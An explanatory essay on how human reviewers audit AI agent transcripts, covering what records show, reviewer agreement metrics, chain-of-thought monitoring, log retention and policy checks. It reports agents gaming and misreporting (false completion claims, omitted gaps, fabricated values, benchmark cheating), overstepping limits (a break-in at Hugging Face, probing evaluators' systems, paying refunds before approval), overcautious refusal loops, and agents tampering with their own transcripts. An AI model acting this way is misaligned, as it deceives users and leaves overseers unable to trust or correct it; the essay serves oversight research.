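# Auditing agent transcripts: what human reviewers need to see to judge tool use and policy compliance

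## What an agent transcript is and what reviewers are asked to decide

An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools. It might look up a booking, ask the customer a question, change the booking and report back. The transcript is the ordered record of one run. It contains the instructions, the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's reasoning where the system keeps it. A reviewer is a person who audits the transcript, which means reading it to judge what the agent did. A model that does the same job is an AI reviewer.

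The language model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes messages to the model, executes tool calls, sets limits and writes the transcript. A tool call is a structured request to run something outside the model, with a tool name and arguments. The tool result is whatever comes back to the agent, including error messages. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A failed run can get the same score whether the model chose badly or the harness cut a tool result short, so the score alone doesn't show which was to blame.

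*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts everything an agent does into reading (retrieving information), writing (altering a database, moving money) and communicating (sending the user a message). A reviewer can then ask whether the agent had the right to see the data it read, whether the rules allow the changes it made, and whether its messages match what the tools returned.

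The policy is the set of rules the agent has to follow, including what it may do and whose permission it needs. The chain of thought is the text a model produces while reasoning, before it acts or answers.

### What the record contains

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the layout of a transcript in a case study of agents working on cybersecurity tasks. A run opens with a system message, which sets out the agent's role and context, and a user message with the task. The model then produces an assistant message, which can contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. If there is a tool call, the next message holds the tool's output, and the loop repeats until the agent solves the task or hits a limit. If there is no tool call, the harness inserts a user message telling the model to carry on. A reviewer who doesn't know that some "user" messages are automated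 can mistake them for a person's requests.

Some transcripts lack one or more of these parts. In the AISI study, one of the nine models left more than three quarters of its commentary messages empty, and the reasoning models from one of the two developers barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high.

Most records also include metadata. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) list timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and in some set-ups file operations and network requests. They note that access to a model's reasoning depends on the model and the set-up.

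The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of an attempt. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for the view of that record that an interface presents to its user, made up of planned steps, descriptions of actions, summaries and screenshots. A reviewer may have only this view, in which case their judgement is limited by what it includes.

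The outcome of an agent's run lies outside the transcript. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A tool result showing success is better evidence than the agent's statement, but a reviewer has to check the database to be sure.

### Who reads transcripts, and why

Evaluators read transcripts to check whether a test measured what they intended. Tests of agents usually end in a pass rate, the share of tasks solved. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a pass rate can hide refusals, software bugs, disruptive actions and false progress reports. The AISI case study covered 6,390 runs, with nine models each attempting 71 tasks ten times. In about 30% of one model's attempts, nearly every message was some variant of an apology and a refusal.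 These attempts counted as failures in the pass rate. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model was able to solve tasks it had never tried.

Scores can also come out too low because of the grading. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, until a researcher found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. (The two changes came together, so the jump doesn't isolate the grading errors.)

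Companies read transcripts of agents already at work. Often they have no answer key, and complaints are a poor substitute because few users complain and fewer explain what went wrong. Anthropic advises sampling transcripts every week and digging deeper where needed, but acknowledges that reading is slow, coverage is patchy, and reviewers tire and differ from one another. These limits have led to interest in scanners, which are programs or AI reviewers that read transcripts and attach labels such as "verified" or "policy violated". The labels can show a reviewer where to look or replace the reviewer's own reading. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool for viewing long evaluation runs and leaves judgements of agent performance to the human reviewer.

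Incident investigators use transcripts to answer broader questions than whether an agent passed its test. In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They wanted to learn the sequence of events, how the agents had worked together, and what reasons the agents gave for joining in. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

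The last group, potentially the largest, is ordinary users returning to a task they left running. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Eight wanted to do something else while the agent worked and come back later. One described coming back as "oh, wait a second, what actually happened?" Software developers seem to be in a similar position. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers who said they oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb and rarely did a full review.

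Such users may most need to find the consequential choices an agent made without telling them, because they can't ask about a choice they don't know exists. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) concentrates on these choices, such as making an assumption where the instructions were incomplete or departing from the instructions.

All these readers judge a run after it has ended. Approving actions during a run is a different job, in which the agent waits while a person allows or blocks one proposed step.

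### Three verdicts, and a fourth answer

"Did the agent do well?" is really three questions. The outcome verdict says whether the result was right, the process verdict whether the steps were sound, and the policy verdict whether the agent kept the rules. A good answer to any one of them is compatible with a bad answer to another:

- Good outcome, bad policy verdict: in a run that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer wanted a refund on a certificate, the booking system rejected this, and the agent put the money on a gift card without asking. The flight change was correct and the test gave full marks, but the policy required explicit confirmation before financial actions.
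- Good policy verdict, bad process: AISI's agents had to find a hidden string and could submit as many attempts as they liked. A lucky guess would have broken no rule and passed the test with no sound step behind it (AISI checked for runs short enough to suggest this and found none).
- Good process, bad outcome: Anthropic describes a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic tests look in one particular place. An agent can write a perfectly good script, follow every instruction and fail.

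Cao and colleagues measured how often runs scored as successes on τ-bench fail other checks. In this benchmark, agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy, and another model plays the customer. For each successful run, they checked whether the agent complied with the policy, stated the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data faithfully, respected the user's wishes, and answered the user's questions. They call a success that fails any of these six checks a corrupt success. The share of successes that were corrupt ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 on the airline tasks. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher overall success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% versus 61%), but a lower rate when only clean successes were counted (16% versus 27%).

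I would read these large numbers with caution. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 was both the AI reviewer and one of the agents under review. This may have biased the results, since Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs. The researchers did check all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. That is good evidence against false alarms, but it can't reveal violations the AI reviewer missed, because the researchers checked only flagged runs. The six checks also carry equal weight, so a misquoted baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment does. I think the study is strong evidence that outcome scores hide faults in the other two verdicts, but weak evidence about how many of those faults are serious.

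In one of the GPT-5 runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then passed her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run got full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and the database was unchanged, which is what the benchmark checked. The colleague had no reason to doubt the note and might well have paid the customer compensation she wasn't entitled to.

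*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect outcome scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found many relatively harmless breaches of required procedure. The most common was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. This accounted for 449 of 723 instances, spread over 128 of 140 runs by Claude. In another 11 instances, the agent skipped a mandatory calculator tool and did the arithmetic in its text, in one case correctly adding 248 and 259 to get 507. The policy verdict is bad in all of these cases, but the process verdict is more arguable. Doing arithmetic without the tool is a real risk even when the answer is right, whereas it is hard to see any problem with the double messages apart from the breach itself.

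The outcome verdict is difficult because somebody has to define what "right" means. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The run failed the test as written, although it gave the user a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen. Users may also revise what they want, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants change their idea of a correct answer during the run. A reviewer who has only the original request may be judging against a standard that the user has since dropped.

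A fourth possible answer to each of the three questions is that the record is not enough to decide. This is the right answer more often than a pass/fail form would suggest. Cao and colleagues concede that their policy checks presuppose explicit rules. Where there is no written policy, reviewers can use the agent's instructions as one, but if those don't cover the case either, there is nothing to check the action against. Data can also be missing. METR notes that its data lacked a small fraction of the activity related to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic recommends instructing AI reviewers to return "Unknown" when they have too little information, because otherwise they may make something up. The same option seems sensible for people, because a reviewer who has to choose between pass and fail will guess when the evidence is insufficient, and anyone who reads the results later won't be able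 to tell the guess from a finding.

"The record does not settle it" means that specific evidence is missing, so it should not be read as a mild pass. A review is more useful when the reviewer names what is missing, such as the policy text, the state of the database, or a tool result omitted from the view. This answer can also apply to one verdict without affecting the others.

### An invented refund transcript

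The following transcript is invented. Later sections refer to its events by number. The agent works for a travel company, and its policy requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $200 before payment.

1. A customer asks for a refund.
2. The agent calls `get_booking`, which returns a refundable fare of $240.
3. The customer confirms the request.
4. At 10:02:05 the agent calls `request_approval`.
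5. At 10:02:09 the agent calls `issue_refund(240)`, and the call succeeds.
6. At 10:03:40 the approval comes back: "granted".
7. The agent tells the customer that the refund was approved and issued.

The outcome looks right. The policy verdict depends on what the reviewer gets to see.

### Measuring how well reviewers judge

Accuracy, the share of runs a reviewer judges correctly, is misleading as the only score in a study of reviewers. If 10 of 100 runs are wrong, a reviewer who passes everything without looking is 90% accurate. A reviewer who checks the runs is only 89% accurate, even though they flag 8 of the 10 wrong runs and pass 81 of the 90 sound ones.

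It helps to split accuracy into the share of wrong runs caught and the share of sound runs passed. The careless reviewer catches 0% of wrong runs and passes 100% of sound ones, while the careful reviewer catches 80% and passes 90%. Overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or verdict when it is wrong, lowers the share of wrong runs caught. Reviewers who become suspicious of everything pass fewer sound runs. Changing how transcripts are displayed could easily raise one share and lower the other, so a study that reports only overall accuracy may miss the effect.

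Both figures can be calculated only if someone knows which runs were wrong. Dubois and colleagues distinguish between objective and subjective features. An objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded, can be measured directly or established by one careful person. For a subjective feature, such as harmfulness or tone, they call for several raters, who will often disagree. Their agreement then has to be measured, but raw agreement overstates their reliability, just as raw accuracy overstates a careless reviewer's, because when almost every run passes, two people can agree most of the time without reading anything.

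Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures the agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged runs at random at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means the judges agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict.

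Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 runs and each flag 10, with 4 flags in common. Each flags 6 runs that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 84, so their raw agreement is (4 + 84) / 100, or 88%. By chance, both would flag a run with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33, which is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is consistent with the small overlap in their flags, since both reviewers flagged only 4 of the 16 runs that at least one of them flagged.

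Kappa depends on how common the flags are. If each reviewer had flagged 50 runs and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky unless problems were about equally common in both. Reviewers with a high kappa can also be wrong, because two people who trust the same misleading summary can agree perfectly.

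## Messages, reasoning and tool calls: what each part of the record can establish

An agent's closing message is the quickest part of a transcript to review because it covers the whole run in plain language, but it is the agent's own account of its work. To find out whether that account is true, a reviewer has to check the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the systems the agent was working on.

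| Part of the record | Good evidence of | Can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task and rules the agent received | Whether it followed them |
| Agent's messages | What the agent told the user | Whether it was true |
| Chain of thought | What the model wrote while working, sometimes including its reasons | What it did, or all of its reasons |
| Tool call with full arguments | What the agent asked a tool to do | Whether the tool did it |
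| Untruncated tool result | What the tool reported back | Whether the report was right, or the task complete |
| State of the outside system afterwards | What changed | Why it changed, and with whose permission |

### What the agent said and what it did

In event 7 of the refund transcript, the agent tells the customer that the refund was approved and issued. This message shows what the customer was told, but the agent could have written it without issuing a refund. In event 5, the harness recorded a call to `issue_refund` with the argument 240, and the tool returned a success result. This record is evidence of a payment, and it doesn't depend on the agent's description of its own work.

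The word "approved" is more problematic. Event 6 supports it, so the approval and the issuing had both happened by the time the agent wrote the message. But most people who read "approved and issued" would assume that the approval came first. An accurate message can therefore still obscure a fact that the policy verdict depends on, in this case the order of events.

Event 5 is also limited as evidence, because only the payment provider's ledger can show that $240 left the account. The ledger does not show whether a supervisor had agreed.

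A message to a customer is also an action, since it may lead them to stop asking for the refund or to spend the money. So a reviewer has to treat event 7 both as something the agent did and as a claim about event 5 that needs checking.

### How often the two come apart

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so length did not prevent the agents from reading every file. The researchers measured reading leniently, counting a file as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result.

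Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Only about a fifth admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

The 67.9% comes from the tool records. The split between claiming, omitting and admitting is less certain, because another model made that judgement from the final report. All five tasks were file reviews, where skipping is easy, so the rates may not carry over to other work.

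Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false claims. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review it hadn't done in only 8 of its 100 runs, but in 54 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Checking each sentence of such a report against the record would reveal no false claim of a full review. The reviewer has to list what the request asked for and look for a tool call that matches each item. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, describes a similar case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add and remove items in Spotify. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

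Other studies compare the agent's claim with the outside system. In Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the term "false success" covers cases where an agent reports a completed action that the system's state contradicts. One airline agent announced a $686 refund of which the database had no record. Among failed runs on τ²-bench, false successes made up 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could check the result independently. This suggests that an independent check discourages false claims, though a single domain can't establish that, as Advani acknowledges. (These are shares of failures. Most runs succeeded.)

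Users also find that agents misreport their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies accounts of failures that users posted, and in 10.3% of them the agent had misstated what it did. In one account, an agent had supposedly updated 15 files, but in one file it had defined a function and never called it. People post about failures more than about successes, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how often agents do this. The accounts do show that users sometimes discover the misstatement only later.

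### What a reviewer needs to judge a tool call

For any single tool call, a reviewer needs to know:

- which tools the agent had
- the exact arguments it passed
- the full result, or the error
- whether the agent used the result afterwards
- if something failed, whether the fault lay with the model, the harness or the tool

Without the list of tools, a reviewer can't tell an agent that ignored a calculator from one that never had one. Reviewers also need the list to interpret a score. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted.

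Reviewers need to see a tool call's exact arguments because short descriptions omit them. If an interface reduces event 5 to "issued the refund", a payment of $420 looks the same as one of $240.

A reviewer can check whether the agent used a tool result by tracing each argument back to its source. The 240 in event 5 matches the fare that `get_booking` returned in event 2. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run that fails this check. After clicking a Pay button, the agent claimed to see a dialog reading "Payment has been completed", but no tool result contained such a dialog. It then created real calendar events using reservation details that had not appeared in any tool result. Each calendar call looks fine by itself, so a reviewer can find the fault only by tracing where the details came from.

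A run of successful results doesn't guarantee a finished task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request (the proposal to merge the work) tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the work never reached the pull request. A reviewer would have to compare the destination in the call with the destination in the request.

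The source of a failure is often the hardest thing to establish. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) looked at what agents tell the user after a tool has failed. With some prompts about a tenth of the answers were dishonest, and with others up to a quarter. In these answers the agent either stated a value it didn't have or made up an excuse for not giving one. What mattered most was whether the tool's response made the failure explicit. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the prompt cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude.

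When an agent makes up a value, the reviewer should check the tool result just before it. If the tool failed but its result carried no error flag, the model still fabricated the value, but the tool contributed to the error. A report that lists only the model as the cause may send the repair to the wrong team.

The harness can also fail to pass on an error that the tool reported. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. The ordinary transcript may not show this, so a reviewer needs the harness's own log to compare what the tool returned with what reached the model. Dubois and colleagues recommend dealing with faults in the environment first when measuring capability, since a missing tool can be mistaken for a lack of skill. Standard errors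 such as "command not found" are an easy place to start because a simple text search finds them.

Reviewers also need to know about the task. CAISI's AI reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and they raised false alarms about unusual solutions. They became more reliable once CAISI supplied the score and the intended solution. CAISI reports this only for AI reviewers, but a person new to the task would lack the same information.

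### Refusals and idle turns in AISI's 6,390 transcripts

The AISI study also looked closely at how its agents used their tools. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent tries to find a hidden string called the "flag". The agents had five tools, one of which only checked submitted flags.

AISI first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks. It then counted messages and tool calls across the whole set, ran keyword searches, and used GPT-4.1 to check a subset of transcripts for particular statements. AISI gave the model one message at a time because it found this more reliable than using whole transcripts.

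Reviewers need to read the arguments passed in tool calls as well as count the calls. The model AISI labels B4, which kept apologising and refusing, called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A chart of tool use would show this as heavy activity, but many of the "flags" the model submitted were apologies. Another model, B5, wrote a standard refusal sentence in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% of them contained a usage-policy warning.

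Other models gave up more gradually. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or gave the user instructions. Three models made such statements in 20–60% of the messages AISI scanned from unsolved tasks. One model wrote a farewell that began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". Models tended to write long messages like this when they had stopped making tool calls.

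AISI told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but its summary of the study reports that two of them did so in fewer than half their turns. Broken tools seem an unlikely explanation, because every model called each tool at least once and the harness failed to parse only a negligible number of calls. But AISI thinks different prompts might have raised the rates. The automatic "continue" messages that followed idle turns also filled the context and may have made the problem worse. The record shows that the agents idled, but not how much of the idling was due to the model and how much to the set-up.

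The study has some weaknesses. AISI had no fixed protocol for the manual reading, and it only spot-checked the GPT-4.1 labels. The scans covered the agents' commentary but not their reasoning or tool calls. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025, and the newest from each developer showed almost none of the gradual giving up, so the specific rates are mostly of historical interest.

### Passes that only the transcript exposes

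Cheating makes agents look more capable, whereas the AISI refusals made them look less capable than they might be. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what an evaluation is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. They distinguish between finding the answer somewhere the agent shouldn't have access to and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task.

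One of CAISI's examples comes from Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag tasks. Many of these come from past competitions, and former competitors have posted solutions online. CAISI found GPT-5 downloading one of these write-ups, searching it for text in the flag format, and submitting what it found. The grader could not detect the copying because the flag was the same one GPT-5 would have obtained by solving the task.

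On CVE-Bench, the agent has to attack a test server through one specified software flaw. In one task, the attack succeeded if the server stopped responding. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and sent the server endless random data until it was overwhelmed. The grader checked only that the server had stopped responding. Only the argument of the tool call shows that the agent had solved a different, easier problem.

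CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that AI reviewers were given the messages, the tool calls and results, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewer had to return a justification and the relevant message numbers, so a person could go straight to the evidence. Successful cheating accounted for at least 4.8% of logs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, and for 0.1–0.3% in each category on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. People confirmed every successful case, but nobody checked all the runs that the AI reviewers passed, so the percentages are minimums.

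A reviewer would be wrong to record all of these as policy violations. CAISI admits that its prompts hadn't forbidden looking up Cybench walkthroughs or required agents to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. The agents' process was bad in both examples, but whether they broke a policy is unclear at best. CAISI has since added both rules.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers newer models released in 2026, reports that every model tested attempted to cheat in some of the cybersecurity runs. One model faced a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

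### Should reviewers see the chain of thought?

Reviewers should see an agent's reasoning because actions often fit more than one motive. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had the agents' raw reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The break-in itself could fit either motive. The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, which rules out a simple misunderstanding.

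*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also provides experimental support, though its setting is some way from agent work. It tests models that pass text through the same layers several times. In some tasks, the prompt contains a cue that may sway the answer, and a monitor has to detect the influence. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In several hand-picked examples, the link to the cue was explicit in the reasoning but missing from the answer. The advantage of seeing the reasoning may be smaller for agents, because fifty tool calls with arguments would give a monitor much more to go on than a final answer does.

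An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Researchers call reasoning faithful when it does. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the evidence for and against faithfulness. In several experiments, models used a hint from the prompt to choose their answer but never mentioned it in their reasoning. Work from 2026 found models that kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. But work from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. That would make the reasoning more useful to reviewers for hard problems than for simple actions, such as sending a refund too early.

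*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents generally carry out the decisions they state, but often fail to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. A reviewer who finds sound reasoning therefore can't assume that a sound decision followed. The measured size of this mismatch varied by an order of magnitude depending on how the researchers extracted the stated decision. A crude rule that took the last matching phrase gave very different results from asking the model to tag its decision explicitly. A reviewer who skims for the agent's conclusion could easily misidentify the decision in the same way as the crude rule.

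Transcripts sometimes lack reasoning for the actions reviewers most need to understand. UK AISI found that models often didn't reason about their cheating at all. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that counted as cheating. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking models about their actions afterwards didn't make up for the missing reasoning, because they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

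Training a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning can also make that reasoning weaker evidence of how the model behaved. Ezell and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

On balance, the evidence favours showing reviewers the agent's reasoning but giving more weight to what it states than to what it omits. If the agent had written before event 5 that it would pay now because the approval was bound to come, this would be strong evidence that it knew the rule. Writing nothing about approval would not show that it was unaware of the rule. In both cases, a reviewer can tell from the calls alone that the agent paid before it had permission. It seems safest to establish what happened from the tool calls and results first, then use the reasoning to explain it.

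A reviewer should also be careful when judging what information the agent had at a given step. In AISI's case study, the harness passed earlier messages back to the model but not its earlier reasoning, so a fact that appeared only in the reasoning at one step was unavailable to the model at the next.

The reasoning may become more or less useful as models change. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that reasoning is worth preserving only if monitoring with it works materially better than monitoring actions alone, and that developers should disclose whether it does. If that advantage shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or action-only monitoring has improved.

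### Gaps in the record

A tool result can be truncated before it reaches the model or only in the reviewer's display, and the verdict depends on which. Suppose the result in event 2 had included a note, far down, that the fare was refundable only as credit. If the harness cut the note, the agent acted reasonably on what it had, but if only the reviewer's display cut it, the agent received the note and ignored it. A record should show where any cut happened and include the full result.

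Summaries cause similar trouble in long runs. When a run outgrows the model's context window, some harnesses replace the older messages with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent no longer sees it, even though it is still in the full transcript. Reviewers therefore need both the original messages and the summary to judge the later steps. Reviewers who see only the original messages may think the agent disobeyed a rule that the harness had dropped, and those who see only the summary may not know the rule existed.

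Redaction removes material on purpose, for privacy or commercial reasons. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. METR also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, though readers have to trust it on this.

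Some activity never enters the main log. Many coding agents start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of a job. In the file-review study, Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 61 of 100 runs. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records and add them to each transcript, because each command-line tool stored them differently. A reviewer with only the main agent's log could have accused it of skipping files that its subagents had read.

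The record can also omit events outside the run. Ezell and colleagues note that a log of browser snapshots may not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Records can also be wrong because they have been changed. In the July 2026 incident, METR found that agents had made small changes to parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even with so few transcripts affected, reviewers can no longer assume that the agent writes the messages and something else writes the record of its actions, which is the assumption behind the distinction between statements and actions.

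The harness should therefore write the record outside the environment in which the agent works, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete it. Reviewers can check this record against a second one from another system, such as the payment provider's log for event 5. If the two disagree, the cause is either tampering or a bug.

At UK AISI, the first sign of an incident came from system monitoring, a record separate from the agents' transcripts. On 28 July 2026, before anyone had looked for a problem in the transcripts, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says this led to the discovery that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

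### What to keep, and for how long

Reviewers can use only what somebody has kept. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and the companies that deploy agents retain three kinds of information:

- activity logs, with every prompt, all outside content that reached the model, its reasoning, responses and actions, the inputs and outputs of each harness component, and timestamps and identifiers
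- system documentation, including the exact model version, its settings and a log of changes to the model and the harness
- tool information, including the tool's version, the instructions the agent had for using it, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction

The tool's state is what ordinary transcripts are most likely to lack. For example, if a shopping cart already held an item when the agent started, a log of the agent's clicks won't show why the customer paid for that item.

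Because full logs contain personal data, Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that investigators be able to ask for the complete ones. Companies would keep complete logs for a default period. They would extend it when something needs investigating, or from the start where the stakes are higher, as with agents that make purchases. The researchers point to Anthropic's practice in 2025 of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to store nothing by default for some approved customers, and the researchers accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases.

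The proposal is based on safety practice in fields such as aviation. Its one case study, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data, relies on public information and mostly shows what was missing. It doesn't show which items would have been worth storing.

Under the EU's AI Act, some logging will become compulsory for "high-risk" systems. mcpblog's *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026) summarises the duties, though this blog post predates the final text of this year's amendments. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the systems are on the market, and let deployers monitor how they operate. Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months.

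The EU AI Act's logging articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the logging articles.

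Many agents will fall outside these duties. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, but an agent that refunds air fares probably doesn't. For systems that qualify, a 30-day default would be too short. The three purposes also don't specify how much detail a log needs, so a company might be able to comply by keeping a list of events without the full tool results. A reviewer then couldn't tell what information the agent had when it acted.

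## Policy compliance: the rule, the permission and the facts

A transcript can show everything an agent did without showing whether the agent was allowed to do it. For a policy verdict, a reviewer needs three things besides the action itself:

- the rule, meaning the text of the policy in force when the agent acted
- the permission, meaning who had authorised what by then
- the facts that decide whether the rule applies, such as the size of a refund

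In the refund transcript, the reviewer has the rule, the permission and the facts, and together they show a violation. Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval, and the supervisor approved this one only after it was paid.

### The refund transcript with one piece missing

Without the rule, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent complied. They see a request for approval, then a payment, then an approval, and nothing looks wrong. If the threshold was $250, the rule didn't apply to this refund. If the policy allowed approval by the end of the day, the agent complied. The call to `request_approval` suggests that some rule existed, but not what it required. Today's policy won't help if the company has changed it since the run.

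Now restore the rule and remove the approval records, events 4 and 6. What remains is a $240 refund and the agent's own claim of approval. A trusting reviewer would pass the run and a strict one would fail it. The strict reviewer has good grounds only if the harness records every approval. If supervisors can also approve refunds by phone, a missing record doesn't prove missing permission, and the verdict is again undecidable. (Even the full transcript has a gap here. Event 6 contains the word "granted" but not who granted it or for how much. That makes no difference to an approval that came too late, but it would matter if the approval had come in time.)

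Finally, if the transcript shows the approvals again but omits the amounts from events 2 and 5, the reviewer knows the rule and that the approval came late, but can't tell whether this refund needed approval. The agent broke the rule if the refund was $240, but not if it was $150.

Permissions are often hard to check because agents obtain them in ordinary conversation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies set money aside to compensate users when an agent breaks a promise, which requires records good enough to settle a claim. In this design, an approval covers one exact tool call. Approval to send Alice an email doesn't cover a different recipient, a changed message or a second email. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested programmed checks on τ³-bench, a newer version of τ-bench. With the original records, the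 checks detected a violation in 18% of the runs that contained one. When the harness also recorded approvals and reasons for cancellation as structured data, the figure rose to 60%. Human reviewers would probably gain less from such records, because they can recognize consent in a conversation where a program can't.

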